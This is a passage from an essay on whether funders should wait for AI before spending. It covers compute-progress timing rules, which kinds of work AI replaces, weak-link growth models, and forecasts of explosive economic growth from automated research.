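They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law. A calculation that would take N months on today's machine takes N × 2^(−w/18) months if the astronomer first waits w months. It therefore finishes after

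w + N × 2^(−w/18) months.

Waiting one more month delays the start by a month but shortens the calculation by about one twenty-sixth, so the calculation finishes sooner only if it would take more than about 26 months. The exact threshold is 18/ln 2 months, where ln 2 is about 0.693. A shorter calculation finishes soonest if it starts now, and a longer one if it waits until new machines can do it in 26 months. A calculation that needs 60 months today should start after about 22 months. It will then finish in about 48 months, a year earlier than if it started now.

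Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied the same idea to spaceflight. Travellers to a distant star might never leave, because a later and faster ship could always overtake them. Kennedy called this an "incentive trap" and showed a way out. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, gives the example of Barnard's Star, six light years away. At ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe to Pluto, the trip would take 12,000 years. If speeds double every century, travellers who wait 690 years can make the trip in 100 years and arrive 790 years from now.

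Travellers can do slightly better by leaving earlier. With a doubling time of a century instead of 18 months, the computing formula gives a wait of about 638 years and a journey of 144, close to the 635 and 145 years that Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes from Kennedy's paper. Travellers who follow this schedule arrive after about 780 years, before anyone who leaves earlier or later.

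The rule also applies to training large AI models. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) showed that if progress grows at a continuous rate g, the longest run worth starting lasts 1/g. Using newer estimates of progress in hardware and algorithms, Epoch AI puts the limit at about 8.6 months, with a plausible range of 6 to 14 months. A company that trains a model for two years will probably lose to one that starts a year later.

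This gives little reason to postpone the drug programme. Suppose AI doubles the speed of drug development every five years. The threshold is then 5/ln 2, or 7.2 years, so a ten-year programme should start after about 2.4 years, but it would finish only five months sooner than if it started today. If five of the ten years are clinical trials that AI can't shorten, only the other five count towards the threshold, and because five is less than 7.2, the programme should start today.

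The case for waiting is weaker still if people can upgrade as they go. Most research projects can, for example by adopting better software when it comes out, whereas a starship's crew can't change engines halfway. When Sevilla and colleagues assumed growing budgets and progress in both hardware and algorithms, the best length for an AI training run rose from 6.5 months to 10.2 if companies could add new hardware during the run.

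All these calculations also assume that progress will continue whether or not anyone in particular waits. *Simulations* (2012), which makes the same calculation for scientific computing, warns that Moore's law only projects a past trend forward, and that the trend will end one day. A commenter on Centauri Dreams spent a year in the 1980s running a calculation on a $100,000 machine that a $400 home computer could later do in under two hours. Waiting would have saved a lot of money, but the commenter would have learned nothing in the meantime, and if every customer had waited, nobody would have paid to develop faster machines.

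### Waiting for the dust to settle

Another argument for waiting involves no calculation. AI may change prices, politics and which problems are urgent, so a charity's present plans could soon make no sense. On this view, the foundation should invest its $300 million and decide what to fund once these changes have become clear.

A 2014 essay from the Global Priorities Project describes people as "nearsighted with respect to time", because the further away a problem is, the harder it is to see which work will help. It estimates that specific research done too early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. The early work might address the wrong risk or duplicate what others would do anyway, and later researchers might have much better tools.

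But the essay is about reducing existential risk, and its main example is someone who spends a decade on AI safety. Anyone who postpones malaria research because AI will change the world also has to ask whether the AI systems of 2035 will be similar enough to today's for current safety research to apply to them. Some safety research will still be useful then and some will not, which is also true of malaria research. So the argument gives no general reason to move money from other causes to AI.

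Waiting also destroys things that are hard to rebuild. If funding for a field stops for eight years, its researchers find other jobs and its students choose other subjects, and there may be nobody left who can use the new opportunities when they come. The 2014 essay therefore recommends doing some work early, such as training people, raising money and correcting a mistaken strategy. It suggests that an hour spent early on attracting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of work later.

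Other research stays useful because its findings, such as whether hens feel pain and which conditions hurt them most, will probably still be true after AI arrives. AI might find those answers faster, but people deciding how to treat hens this year need them now. Training call-centre workers in a poor country makes more sense to delay, because AI could eliminate those jobs before the trainees finish.

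The advice to wait also lacks an obvious end date. With λ = 10%, a foundation that waits for AI to arrive has a 37% chance of still waiting after ten years. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the changes are already under way, when only hasty responses will be possible. The foundation would do better to postpone only the decisions that depend on how AI turns out.

### Giving to people who will be richer

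Giving money to poor people may do less good later. If AI makes them much richer, an extra dollar will matter less to them, even if AI has not replaced the charity that provides it.

Economists describe this with a *utility function*, which relates a person's consumption c to their wellbeing. One common choice is −1/c, under which wellbeing rises with consumption but each extra dollar adds less than the last. An extra dollar is worth 1/c², so a person who becomes ten times richer values it a hundredth as much as before. For that person, a 1% rise in income is ten times as many dollars, each worth a hundredth as much, so it adds a tenth as much wellbeing.

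This result depends heavily on the choice of function. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, another common assumption, a 1% gain is worth the same to rich and poor. GiveWell's function lies between these two, with a 1% gain worth about a quarter as much after a tenfold increase in wealth.

The replacement formula also covers the wealth effect, even though nothing replaces the project. If AI makes people ten times richer on arrival and the utility function is −1/c, a project that permanently raises income by 1% loses 90% of its later value, so s = 0.9. With r = 2% and λ = 10%, the project keeps 25% of its total value, only a little more than if AI had made it worthless on arrival.

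This is a reason to give sooner, and one large funder has acted partly on it. Coefficient Giving announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (July 2026) that it was raising the allocation from an earlier commitment of $175 million. Its main reason was that it expects other donors to give much more in future, so it wants to fund the best opportunities before they do and help charities grow enough to use the later money. AI was a secondary reason. If the AI transition goes safely, the world could become much richer and need less aid, so a fixed sum set aside for global health should be spent sooner.

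Saving lives doesn't lose value in the same way, because a child who survives gains more if the world becomes richer. Coefficient Giving has therefore requested proposals for research on whether funders should change how they weigh health against income.

But poor people may not get richer. The same request describes a future in which AI takes over the call-centre and software work that poor countries sell abroad, and factories move back to rich countries. With the utility function −1/c, someone whose income halved would value a 1% gain twice as much as before.

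## Which problems a general problem-solving technology solves and which it leaves

What a project is worth now depends heavily on the share of its job that AI will eventually do (s in the replacement formula), and people usually guess that share. Someone who says that AI will cure malaria, end factory farming and fix the climate is assuming that s is close to 1 for all three, although the problems have little in common. An AI that is extremely good at inventing things might solve one of them and make little difference to another.

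### Rethink Priorities' test

Clatterbuck and colleagues at Rethink Priorities suggest making the guess less arbitrary by starting with what has to go right for a project to succeed. Somebody may have to invent something. Companies have to be able to make it at a price people will pay. Governments have to permit it and sometimes fund it, and the public has to accept it. They argue that AI alone is less likely to solve a problem if success depends on more of these conditions, especially if the conditions are independent.

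Suppose a project needs all four, with a 30% chance of getting the invention and a 50% chance of getting each of the others. The chance of success is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 4%. If AI raises the chance of the invention to 95%, the overall chance rises to only about 12%, so the project will probably still fail even though AI has nearly solved the scientific problem.

The next step in the test is to assess how good AI is at each dimension. In 2025 the team was most confident about invention, expected AI to help with economics by making things more efficient, and was much less sure about politics and culture. They wrote that AI already had a Nobel prize in chemistry, but that its prospects for the peace prize were "much murkier".

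How much AI helps solve a problem also depends on whether opponents will use it to make the problem worse. No industry profits from malaria, so hardly anyone will use AI to make the parasite more resistant to drugs, though the team notes that a terrorist might. Campaigners for democracy, however, face authoritarian governments that can use the same AI to strengthen their control.

The test's last criterion is when a project produces its benefits. Slow projects are at greater risk from AI, but some could gain from it. If animal advocates influence the values that developers give their AI systems, powerful AI might multiply the effect of their work instead of wiping it out.

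The test is useful because it makes anyone who says "AI will solve it" explain which part AI will solve. It doesn't produce a score, and the team offered its own ratings of different causes only as an illustration.

### HIV, meat and the climate

For HIV, people have already done most of the inventing. Modern drugs let someone with the virus live a nearly normal lifespan, but only if a clinic keeps supplying them, and in many poor countries the United States paid for much of that supply. In 2025 the American government dismantled its aid agency, USAID, along with much of the staff and funding that delivered the treatment. The Rethink Priorities team puts the death toll of this political failure at 14 million between 2025 and 2030. That figure matches an estimate by Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet*, which covers all of USAID's programmes, so HIV accounts for only part of it.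 A better drug might have softened the effects of the budget decision, because a drug taken twice a year needs fewer clinic visits than one taken daily, but it would not have changed the decision itself.

Factory farming looks easier for AI to solve, because a new product could replace the old one without any agreement about ethics. Suppose AI finds a way to grow meat from cells at a fraction of the cost of raising animals. Companies would still have to build the plants, which the team expected to take years. A commenter thought the change might take only a couple of years, because AI could design an efficient process from the start, investors would rush in once they saw it work, and builders could put up many plants at once. The team agreed but said the main obstacles were social and legal.

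Those obstacles already exist. Italy banned cultured meat in 2023 and Florida did so in 2024, long before it was cheap enough to threaten ordinary farms. Many people are reluctant to eat meat substitutes. Large meat companies can use AI to lobby, to advertise and to run their own farms more profitably. The AI itself may also be an obstacle. If developers align it with what most people want today, it will give only a little weight to the welfare of chickens and could help factory farming grow.

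A low enough price might weaken these obstacles. The team considered a future in which mass production makes cultured meat far cheaper than chicken while most people still dislike the idea. Shoppers might then change their habits quickly, in which case the four dimensions are no longer independent. If cheap cultured meat raises the chance of economic success to 95% and of public acceptance to 80%, while the legal chance stays at 50%, the overall chance rises from 12% to 36%. A campaigner who believes this should probably spend less on advertising cultured meat and more on fighting bans.

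Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar claim about the climate in *The Intelligence Age* (2024), listing "fixing the climate" among the triumphs that AI would eventually make commonplace. Within days, James Temple of *MIT Technology Review* answered in *Sorry, AI won't "fix" climate change* (2024) that people already have many of the technologies they need, and that the hard part is getting them built despite cost, politics and local opposition.

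Temple is right about electricity. Solar panels already exist, and the prospect of AI is a poor reason to delay a power line that is ready to build. The argument is weaker for cement, steel and aviation, where clean methods still cost much more than dirty ones. A much cheaper clean process would also remove some of the political difficulty, just as cheap cultured meat might. But oil and gas producers can use AI too, for instance to extract fuel at lower cost, so clean technology could have to compete with cheaper fossil fuels.

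### What AI had replaced by late 2026

The clearest cases of replacement come from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is about waves, which can focus very sharply for a moment but can't stay that sharp, so a wave's average over a stretch of time is much gentler.

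The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case early in 2025, one of the most celebrated results of that year. OpenAI's model produced a proof for every dimension on October 18, 2026, and the company had a computer-checked version in Lean the next day. *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (凤凰网, 2026) points out that the human result became a special case of an AI result in about a year and a half.

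Wang and Zahl's theorem still had value, because mathematicians had it a year and a half before AI would have produced it and could learn from the method. Someone who began work on the four-dimensional case in the summer of 2026 would have gained far less. Many other mathematicians are in that position, because OpenAI had published findings on more than 300 problems earlier in October, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (2026).

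AI has also made progress on historical ciphers, such as encrypted letters that historians and amateurs had failed to decipher. It can propose a key, test it on the text and try another if the result is nonsense, repeating this far more times than a person could.

AI has also changed the hobby of rebuilding video games. Companies usually sell a game as a finished program, without the source code its programmers wrote, and volunteer teams used to spend years reconstructing that code. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI for this work, which is called decompilation. The replacement formula includes the rebuilt games, which can now arrive sooner, but leaves out a possible loss, the pleasure volunteers took in working them out together.

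### Why work that is easy to check went first

In all three cases, checking an answer is easy. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. The right key to a cipher turns gibberish into sentences, and a wrong key almost never does. Software can automatically compare a rebuilt game with the original.

Even an unreliable problem-solver is useful if checking its answers costs little. Suppose each of an AI's attempts at a problem has a 1% chance of being right. If a computer can check attempts for almost nothing, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of including a correct one, and the computer will find it. Now suppose the same AI's attempts must each be checked with a $20 million clinical trial. The foundation's $300 million would pay for 15 trials, and the chance of success would be only 14%.

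The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, doubts that success on such problems will carry over to others. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system behind the earlier October results might be a real step towards general intelligence or "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". He complained that OpenAI had not explained its procedure or disclosed how often the system failed. His doubt about how far the results generalise is fair, but it does not affect whether the proofs are correct. The ciphers and games do little to settle it, because they are easy to check too.

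Also, in all three kinds of work, everything the AI needed was already on a computer, a failed attempt hurt nobody, no official had to give permission, and nobody was trying to stop the AI. With so few cases, it is hard to tell how much each feature contributed.

Even in mathematics, AI left some work for people to do. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to try to understand them. By November 5, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), a weekly column on mathematics and AI, was reporting that mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs.

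OpenAI's October announcement also included a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Hundreds of papers relied on this widely held assumption about the minimum time any computer needs to solve certain logic problems. The proof means that faster methods may exist for many tasks, but 杨 (2026) notes in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that finding and applying them will take much more research. Researchers who set out to prove a result have therefore lost more to AI than those who set out to explain or apply one.

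### Work that AI does unevenly

AI's record on longer and messier tasks is mixed, even inside the companies that build it. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share was 35%, up from 13%. Results also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

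EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures understate the agents' improvement if researchers now hand over harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned to pick easier ones. The researchers value the help. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep their agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff.

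The 25% figure suggests that ease of checking doesn't fully explain where agents succeed. An engineer can test whether serving code runs and how fast it is, but agents still failed at three tasks in four. One possible reason is that checking helps most when it covers everything that matters, and a test of one piece of serving code can miss a failure elsewhere in the large, changing system the code has to fit into.

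AI has not yet taken over all of AI research. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for Epoch AI, answers "No" based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agents' work, because research has many potential bottlenecks. But the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finish nearly tripled in seven months, so someone planning a five-year project can't assume that today's failures will last.

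Driving is a harder case because mistakes happen in public. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has reported that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. But a driverless car can encounter something unusual, such as a road closed for construction, and a single bad response could hurt someone.

A driverless-car company can't try 499 bad ways through a construction closure the way a mathematician can discard 499 bad proofs. An authority can also withdraw permission from a system with a good average record. These limits can slow the replacement of drivers without ruling it out.

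A company can use AI a great deal, and replace some work with it, yet see little change in its profits. If every company in an industry uses AI to cut its costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits where they were. A company can also save its employees a lot of time without reorganising enough to benefit from it.

De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Innovating with Generative AI*: AI often moves an obstacle instead of removing it. A company that asks AI for product ideas gets many more of them, but the people who choose between them are then overloaded and fall back on rules of thumb that favour the familiar. After a launch, AI can summarise far more customer comments than staff could read, but managers may still pick out the parts that confirm what they had already decided. De Freitas and colleagues also know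 of no current AI fix for predicting how a product will spread from one group of people to another.

Some knowledge also isn't available for AI to learn from. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of lead users, people with needs so unusual that they build their own equipment and learn things through practice that nobody has written down. The Rethink Priorities team mentions footpad dermatitis, a skin disease of the feet in farmed chickens. Somebody has to look at the chickens' feet to find out how common it is. Sensors in the floor might do this one day, but for a while it may be cheaper to pay a person.

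De Freitas and colleagues expect some of these obstacles to shrink as AI improves, but think any foreseeable technology is unlikely to remove those rooted in lasting features of human psychology and organisations. That seems too confident, because persuading people is as social a task as any, and AI has quickly become good at it.

### Persuasion and politics

The test's 2025 rating of AI on politics and culture now looks too low. Experiments have found that a conversation with AI can change people's political opinions and that AI can be at least as persuasive as a human opponent in a debate. A charity that plans to spend years training campaigners should allow for the possibility that AI will do part of their job before the training ends.

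The setting probably matters a lot, though. If a chatbot mostly helps people with recipes and homework, and slips in an argument about economic policy whenever the subject comes up, its users might hardly notice, whereas someone who has agreed to a long, open discussion has to think about the arguments. A campaign that wanted large effects might therefore first have to get people to agree to the conversation, and many people would not agree to discuss chicken farming or building permits.

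Changing a law also takes more than persuading people. Someone has to draft it, build a majority and defend it in court, and opponents can use AI at every stage. If an animal charity and the meat industry both gain a canvasser three times as good as the old ones, the result may depend on who can pay for more conversations, which is probably the industry. AI could write the campaign for faster permits, one of the foundation's institutional reforms, but it could also write a detailed objection for every neighbour who wants to stop a building.

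Causes without organised opponents could gain more from AI. Few people campaign against bed nets or HIV clinics, so an AI that is good at raising donations could bring in money for them without also helping equally active opponents. AI is better at politics and culture than the team assumed in 2025, but this makes a problem much easier to solve only when one side accounts for most of its use.

### Features that make replacement more or less likely

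The list below ranks work by how likely AI is to replace it, from most to least likely. The order is a judgement based on the cases above and is least certain in the middle. A project can have several of these features, and the one furthest down the list usually determines how fast the project moves.

1. Replacement is very likely, and has often happened already, when a computer can check the whole answer cheaply, as it can for a formal proof or a rebuilt game.
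2. It is likely when people can see quickly whether an attempt has worked, as with a deciphered letter or a request for a donation.
3. It is fairly likely within a few years when the work stays on a computer but has to fit into a larger system, like the code that serves AI models.
4. Partial replacement is likely when the answer depends on a physical trial or on facts that nobody has recorded. AI can plan the study and analyse the results, but the trial still takes time and someone has to collect the data.
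5. Replacement is likely to be patchy when mistakes can injure people, because regulators may allow AI in some places and bar it from others.
6. It is unlikely through AI alone when governments have to agree or the public has to change its habits, unless an invention becomes cheap enough to change their minds.
7. It is least likely when well-funded opponents can use the same AI, as in the campaign against factory farming.

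## Why the inputs a technology cannot supply can gain value

AI can make the work it doesn't replace more valuable. For instance, when AI finds more promising drugs than hospitals can test, each extra place in a clinical trial does more good.

Testing is then a *weak link*, a necessary task that limits total output however well people or machines do the others. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes the best-known example, the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle exploded because cold weather had made its O-rings, the rubber seals between rocket sections, too brittle to hold. Excellent engines and computers could not make up for a bad seal. The accident helped inspire the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development.

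### A model of weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this idea into a model of the American economy. Output depends on many tasks. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. The tasks themselves are complements, so a farm that ploughs well still needs a person or machine to plant the seed.

If Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, total output is

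Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)).

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is above 1, an unlimited amount of one task makes output unlimited. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task in unlimited supply adds zero to the sum and the scarce tasks limit output. If every task but one were unlimited, output would equal the amount of the remaining task. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3.

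The arithmetic is easier with σ = 0.5, because the exponent is then −1. With two equally important inputs, A and B, and a scale on which output starts at 1, the formula becomes

Y = 2/(1/A + 1/B).

Let A be drug design, which AI can do, and B be clinical trials, which it can't. Both start at 1. If AI raises A to 10, output rises to 2/(0.1 + 1), or 1.82. A tenfold improvement in design less than doubles the supply of new medicines, and an infinite improvement would only double it.

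The marginal value of trials is the slope of Y with respect to B, or Y²/(2B²). It rises from 0.5 to 1.65, so an extra trial adds more than three times as much as before. The marginal value of design falls from 0.5 to 0.017. One more unit of trials now adds a hundred times as much as one more unit of design, so someone with money for one more unit of either should choose trials.

The advantage lasts only while trials stay scarce. If other funders notice the same opportunity and raise B to 10 as well, the marginal value of trials falls back to 0.5.

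Damage to a weak link also reduces output more when the other input is abundant. With both inputs at 1, losing half the trials cuts output by a third. With A at 10, it cuts output by 48%, while losing half the design capacity would cut it by only 8%. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that weak links could delay AI's benefits and hasten its harms. Curing a disease requires every step to work, but someone who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory needs to break only one. By this reasoning, protecting such places also becomes more valuable as AI improves.

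### Value, share and replacement

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the marginal value of B rises, whether B's share of total output rises, and whether the technology can make B itself. The table shows the effect of raising A from 1 to 10 for different values of σ, with B fixed at 1. In every row, output starts at 1, the marginal value of B at 0.5 and B's share at 50%. B's share is its marginal value times its quantity, divided by output. In a competitive market, the owners of B would earn this share of output.

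| σ | Output | Marginal value of B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.34 | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 91% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 1.58 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.33 | 1.04 | 24% |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.50 | 0.50 | 9% |

B can gain value while its share of the total shrinks. At σ = 2, an extra unit of B is worth twice as much as before, but B earns less than a quarter of the total instead of half. A falling share of income for human work would therefore not show that the work had become less useful.

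A funder cannot tell from either figure whether AI will replace B. AI replaces B only when it can also do B's work. Suppose AI learns to simulate patients so well that regulators accept the results, and each unit of A can now do the work of a unit of B. Ten units of A and one of B are then best split into 5.5 units of each kind of work, for an output of 5.5. An extra unit of ordinary trials is worth 0.5 again, and ordinary trials earn 9% of the total. These numbers match those for perfect substitutes in the table, because AI can now do either job.

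Jones used radiology as an example in a May 2026 talk based partly on this work. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones argues that radiologists do more than read scans, so a machine that helps with scans can make the rest of their work more valuable. He expects wages to fall, however, in jobs where AI can do every task, such as driving for Uber.

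The replacement formula also covers gains, because s, the share of the benefits that AI takes away, can be negative. If the yearly benefit of a permanent project rises from 0.5 to 1.65 when AI arrives, s is −2.3. With a 2% discount rate and a 10% yearly chance of arrival, the project is worth 2.9 times as much as it would be without AI. If AI instead replaced the project on arrival, the project would be worth only 17% as much as without AI. A foundation that thinks these outcomes are equally likely should value the project at about 1.5 times its worth without AI. The possibility that AI will one day run trials is therefore a weak argument against paying for trial capacity now.

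That calculation counts output, but extra output matters less to people who are already rich. Suppose everyone's consumption rises with Y and wellbeing is −1/c, the function from the earlier discussion of wealth. Wellbeing is then −(1/A + 1/B)/2, so raising A doesn't change how much wellbeing an extra unit of B provides. The gain in output and the falling value of money cancel exactly. If wellbeing follows the logarithm of consumption, the marginal value of B still rises, but only from 0.5 to 0.91, rather than to 1.65. The full gain applies only when the benefits go to people whom AI hasn't made richer, such as malaria patients in a country that AI has barely reached.

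### What automation has done so far

Computers are the best evidence that σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace everything else, that share should have risen sharply. In the drug example, A's share also falls once A becomes abundant.

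Jones and Tonetti also draw on estimates of how easily capital can replace labour in general. One review of these estimates puts the average elasticity at 0.3, and two recent papers put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Because these figures include the effect of firms handing new tasks to machines and σ does not, σ should be lower.

Their main historical exercise estimates what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, because the tasks people still did by hand would have limited the gains from better machines. Productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined, actually grew by 1.2% a year, enough to multiply it by 2.4 over the period. Without the lost growth, it would have risen by only about 12%.

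The figure depends on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, the method no longer shows that machines improved much faster than people, and so no longer supports the 87% figure. With the original estimates but σ = 0.1, the loss is still at least 57%. The direction of the result is believable, but the exact number is unreliable.

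The same model gives a simple answer to what perfect AI would do for one kind of work. If a set of tasks earns a share s of income and becomes infinitely productive, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Here s is a share of income, unlike the s in the replacement formula. Software is about 2% of the American economy. Infinite software would make the country 2% richer if σ is 0.5, and less than 1% richer if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider all work that could be done remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of the economy. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 19% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if σ is 0.5, and by nearly 240% if σ is 0.75. The gain therefore depends heavily on σ, even among values below 1.

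These results are narrower than they seem. The 2% covers what software does today, and AI is important largely because it turns other work into software. In the remote-work calculation, displaced workers also stay idle. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour available for them, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%.

People also care about things other than output. Conversable Economist accepts that growth effects will probably be modest for a decade or two, but suggests that better health could matter more than the growth. Several extra decades of healthy life would be worth far more to most people than a 19% rise in income.

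### An explosion in six years or in decades

The weak-link model allows for very fast growth eventually. When Jones and Tonetti use it to simulate future growth, automation helps people find new ideas, and those ideas allow more automation. Their simulations differ mainly in how fast machines improve.

In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of American business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The fast simulation begins with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so the American economy is not yet on that path.

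Whether every task can be automated matters a great deal in the long run. If machines became infinitely good at 95% of tasks and people always had to do the other 5%, output would rise about 3.6 times and then grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti mention comforting a confused dementia patient at night and running a kindergarten classroom as tasks that might remain. In the slow simulation, though, the paths with and without permanent human tasks look the same for about 75 years. We can't yet tell from economic statistics which path the world is on.

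Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find a much more extreme result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time, within six years.

Progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Better AI software can help engineers design chips, and better chips let companies run more AI. A larger economy can also pay for more research of every kind. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find.

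An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips speeds up progress in its own field by 0.7% and in the other by 0.5%. In the equation used for Good's intelligence explosion, dA/dt = A^φ, each field alone has a φ of 0.7, so someone who studied them separately would predict that growth slows down. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 0.7% + 0.5% = 1.2%. Together they have a φ of 1.2, and growth accelerates without limit.

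### Why the forecasts differ

The value of σ explains part of the gap. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of all the feedback in their model with one number, Φ, and growth explodes if it is above 1. It is roughly

Φ = (0.5% + x/(1 − σ))/3%,

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is how fast people improve at their own tasks, and 3% is the growth rate of the whole economy. With the historical x of 1.7% and σ = 0.3, Φ is just under 1. Raising σ to 0.5 and leaving everything else alone gives 1.3, so a disagreement about σ that past data can barely settle decides whether growth eventually explodes.

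The speed of automation matters even more. With the computer industry's x of about 4%, Φ rises to 2 without any change in σ. At 1.7% a year, machines take over half of the remaining human tasks in about 41 years, and at 4% they do so in about 17. Davidson and colleagues start from fully automated software research and find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough.

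Critics think the historical rates are a poor guide. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly arguing that automation will happen sooner than Jones expects. The fastest scenario in Jones's updated simulations reaches 13%. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti fit their model to decades of data in which the last few years of AI progress carry little weight.

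Coey also notes that the model leaves out the kind of spillovers that Davidson and colleagues emphasise. Its single stock of ideas improves every task, so AI research can't speed itself up separately from the rest of the economy. Inventors in the model also can't concentrate on bottlenecks, where an invention would earn the most. Coey suggests adding "digital workers", whose numbers could grow with investment instead of with the human population. That would weaken the model's main limit on growth, which is that people improve slowly.

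These are good objections to treating 2.5% growth as a forecast, but they don't establish a particular higher rate, and Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model with them. The incentive to remove bottlenecks is also less effective where money can't buy a quick solution, as with a trial that must follow patients for five years, or the legal and cultural obstacles that cheap cultured meat would face.

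Computing power, or *compute*, may be a weak link in AI research. Researchers need it to test their ideas, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for compute. They compared spending on researchers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek as prices changed between 2014 and 2024.

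One version of the analysis gives an elasticity of 2.58, so cleverer researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips. The other gives −0.10, which is impossible in the model but not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The first version counts compute, and the second counts experiments near the size of the companies' largest models. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies devoted more of their spending to it, which suggests that the two are substitutes. But the largest models also grew, so the price of a single experiment near that size rose faster than wages, and by that measure experiments and researchers are complements.

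Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They urge caution, and it would be wrong to cite either number as a finding about the real world.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also call those estimates inconclusive and take a more direct approach. They calculate that AI progress would accelerate without more people or chips if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. It seems to be rising, so they don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

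They also describe how an acceleration could fizzle. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each using part of the total resources, and AI can improve only one of them. Overall efficiency A then follows 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. This is the same kind of formula as in the drug example. Progress is rapid while the improvable process still uses a large share of the resources, then stalls once the other process uses almost all of them.

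Another limit is how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines a robot factory that hires an unlimited number of today's engineers. They still couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and notes instantly. But if methods for dividing the work improve too slowly, automating research could raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks a growth explosion is more likely than not, and argues mainly that its timing is hard to predict.

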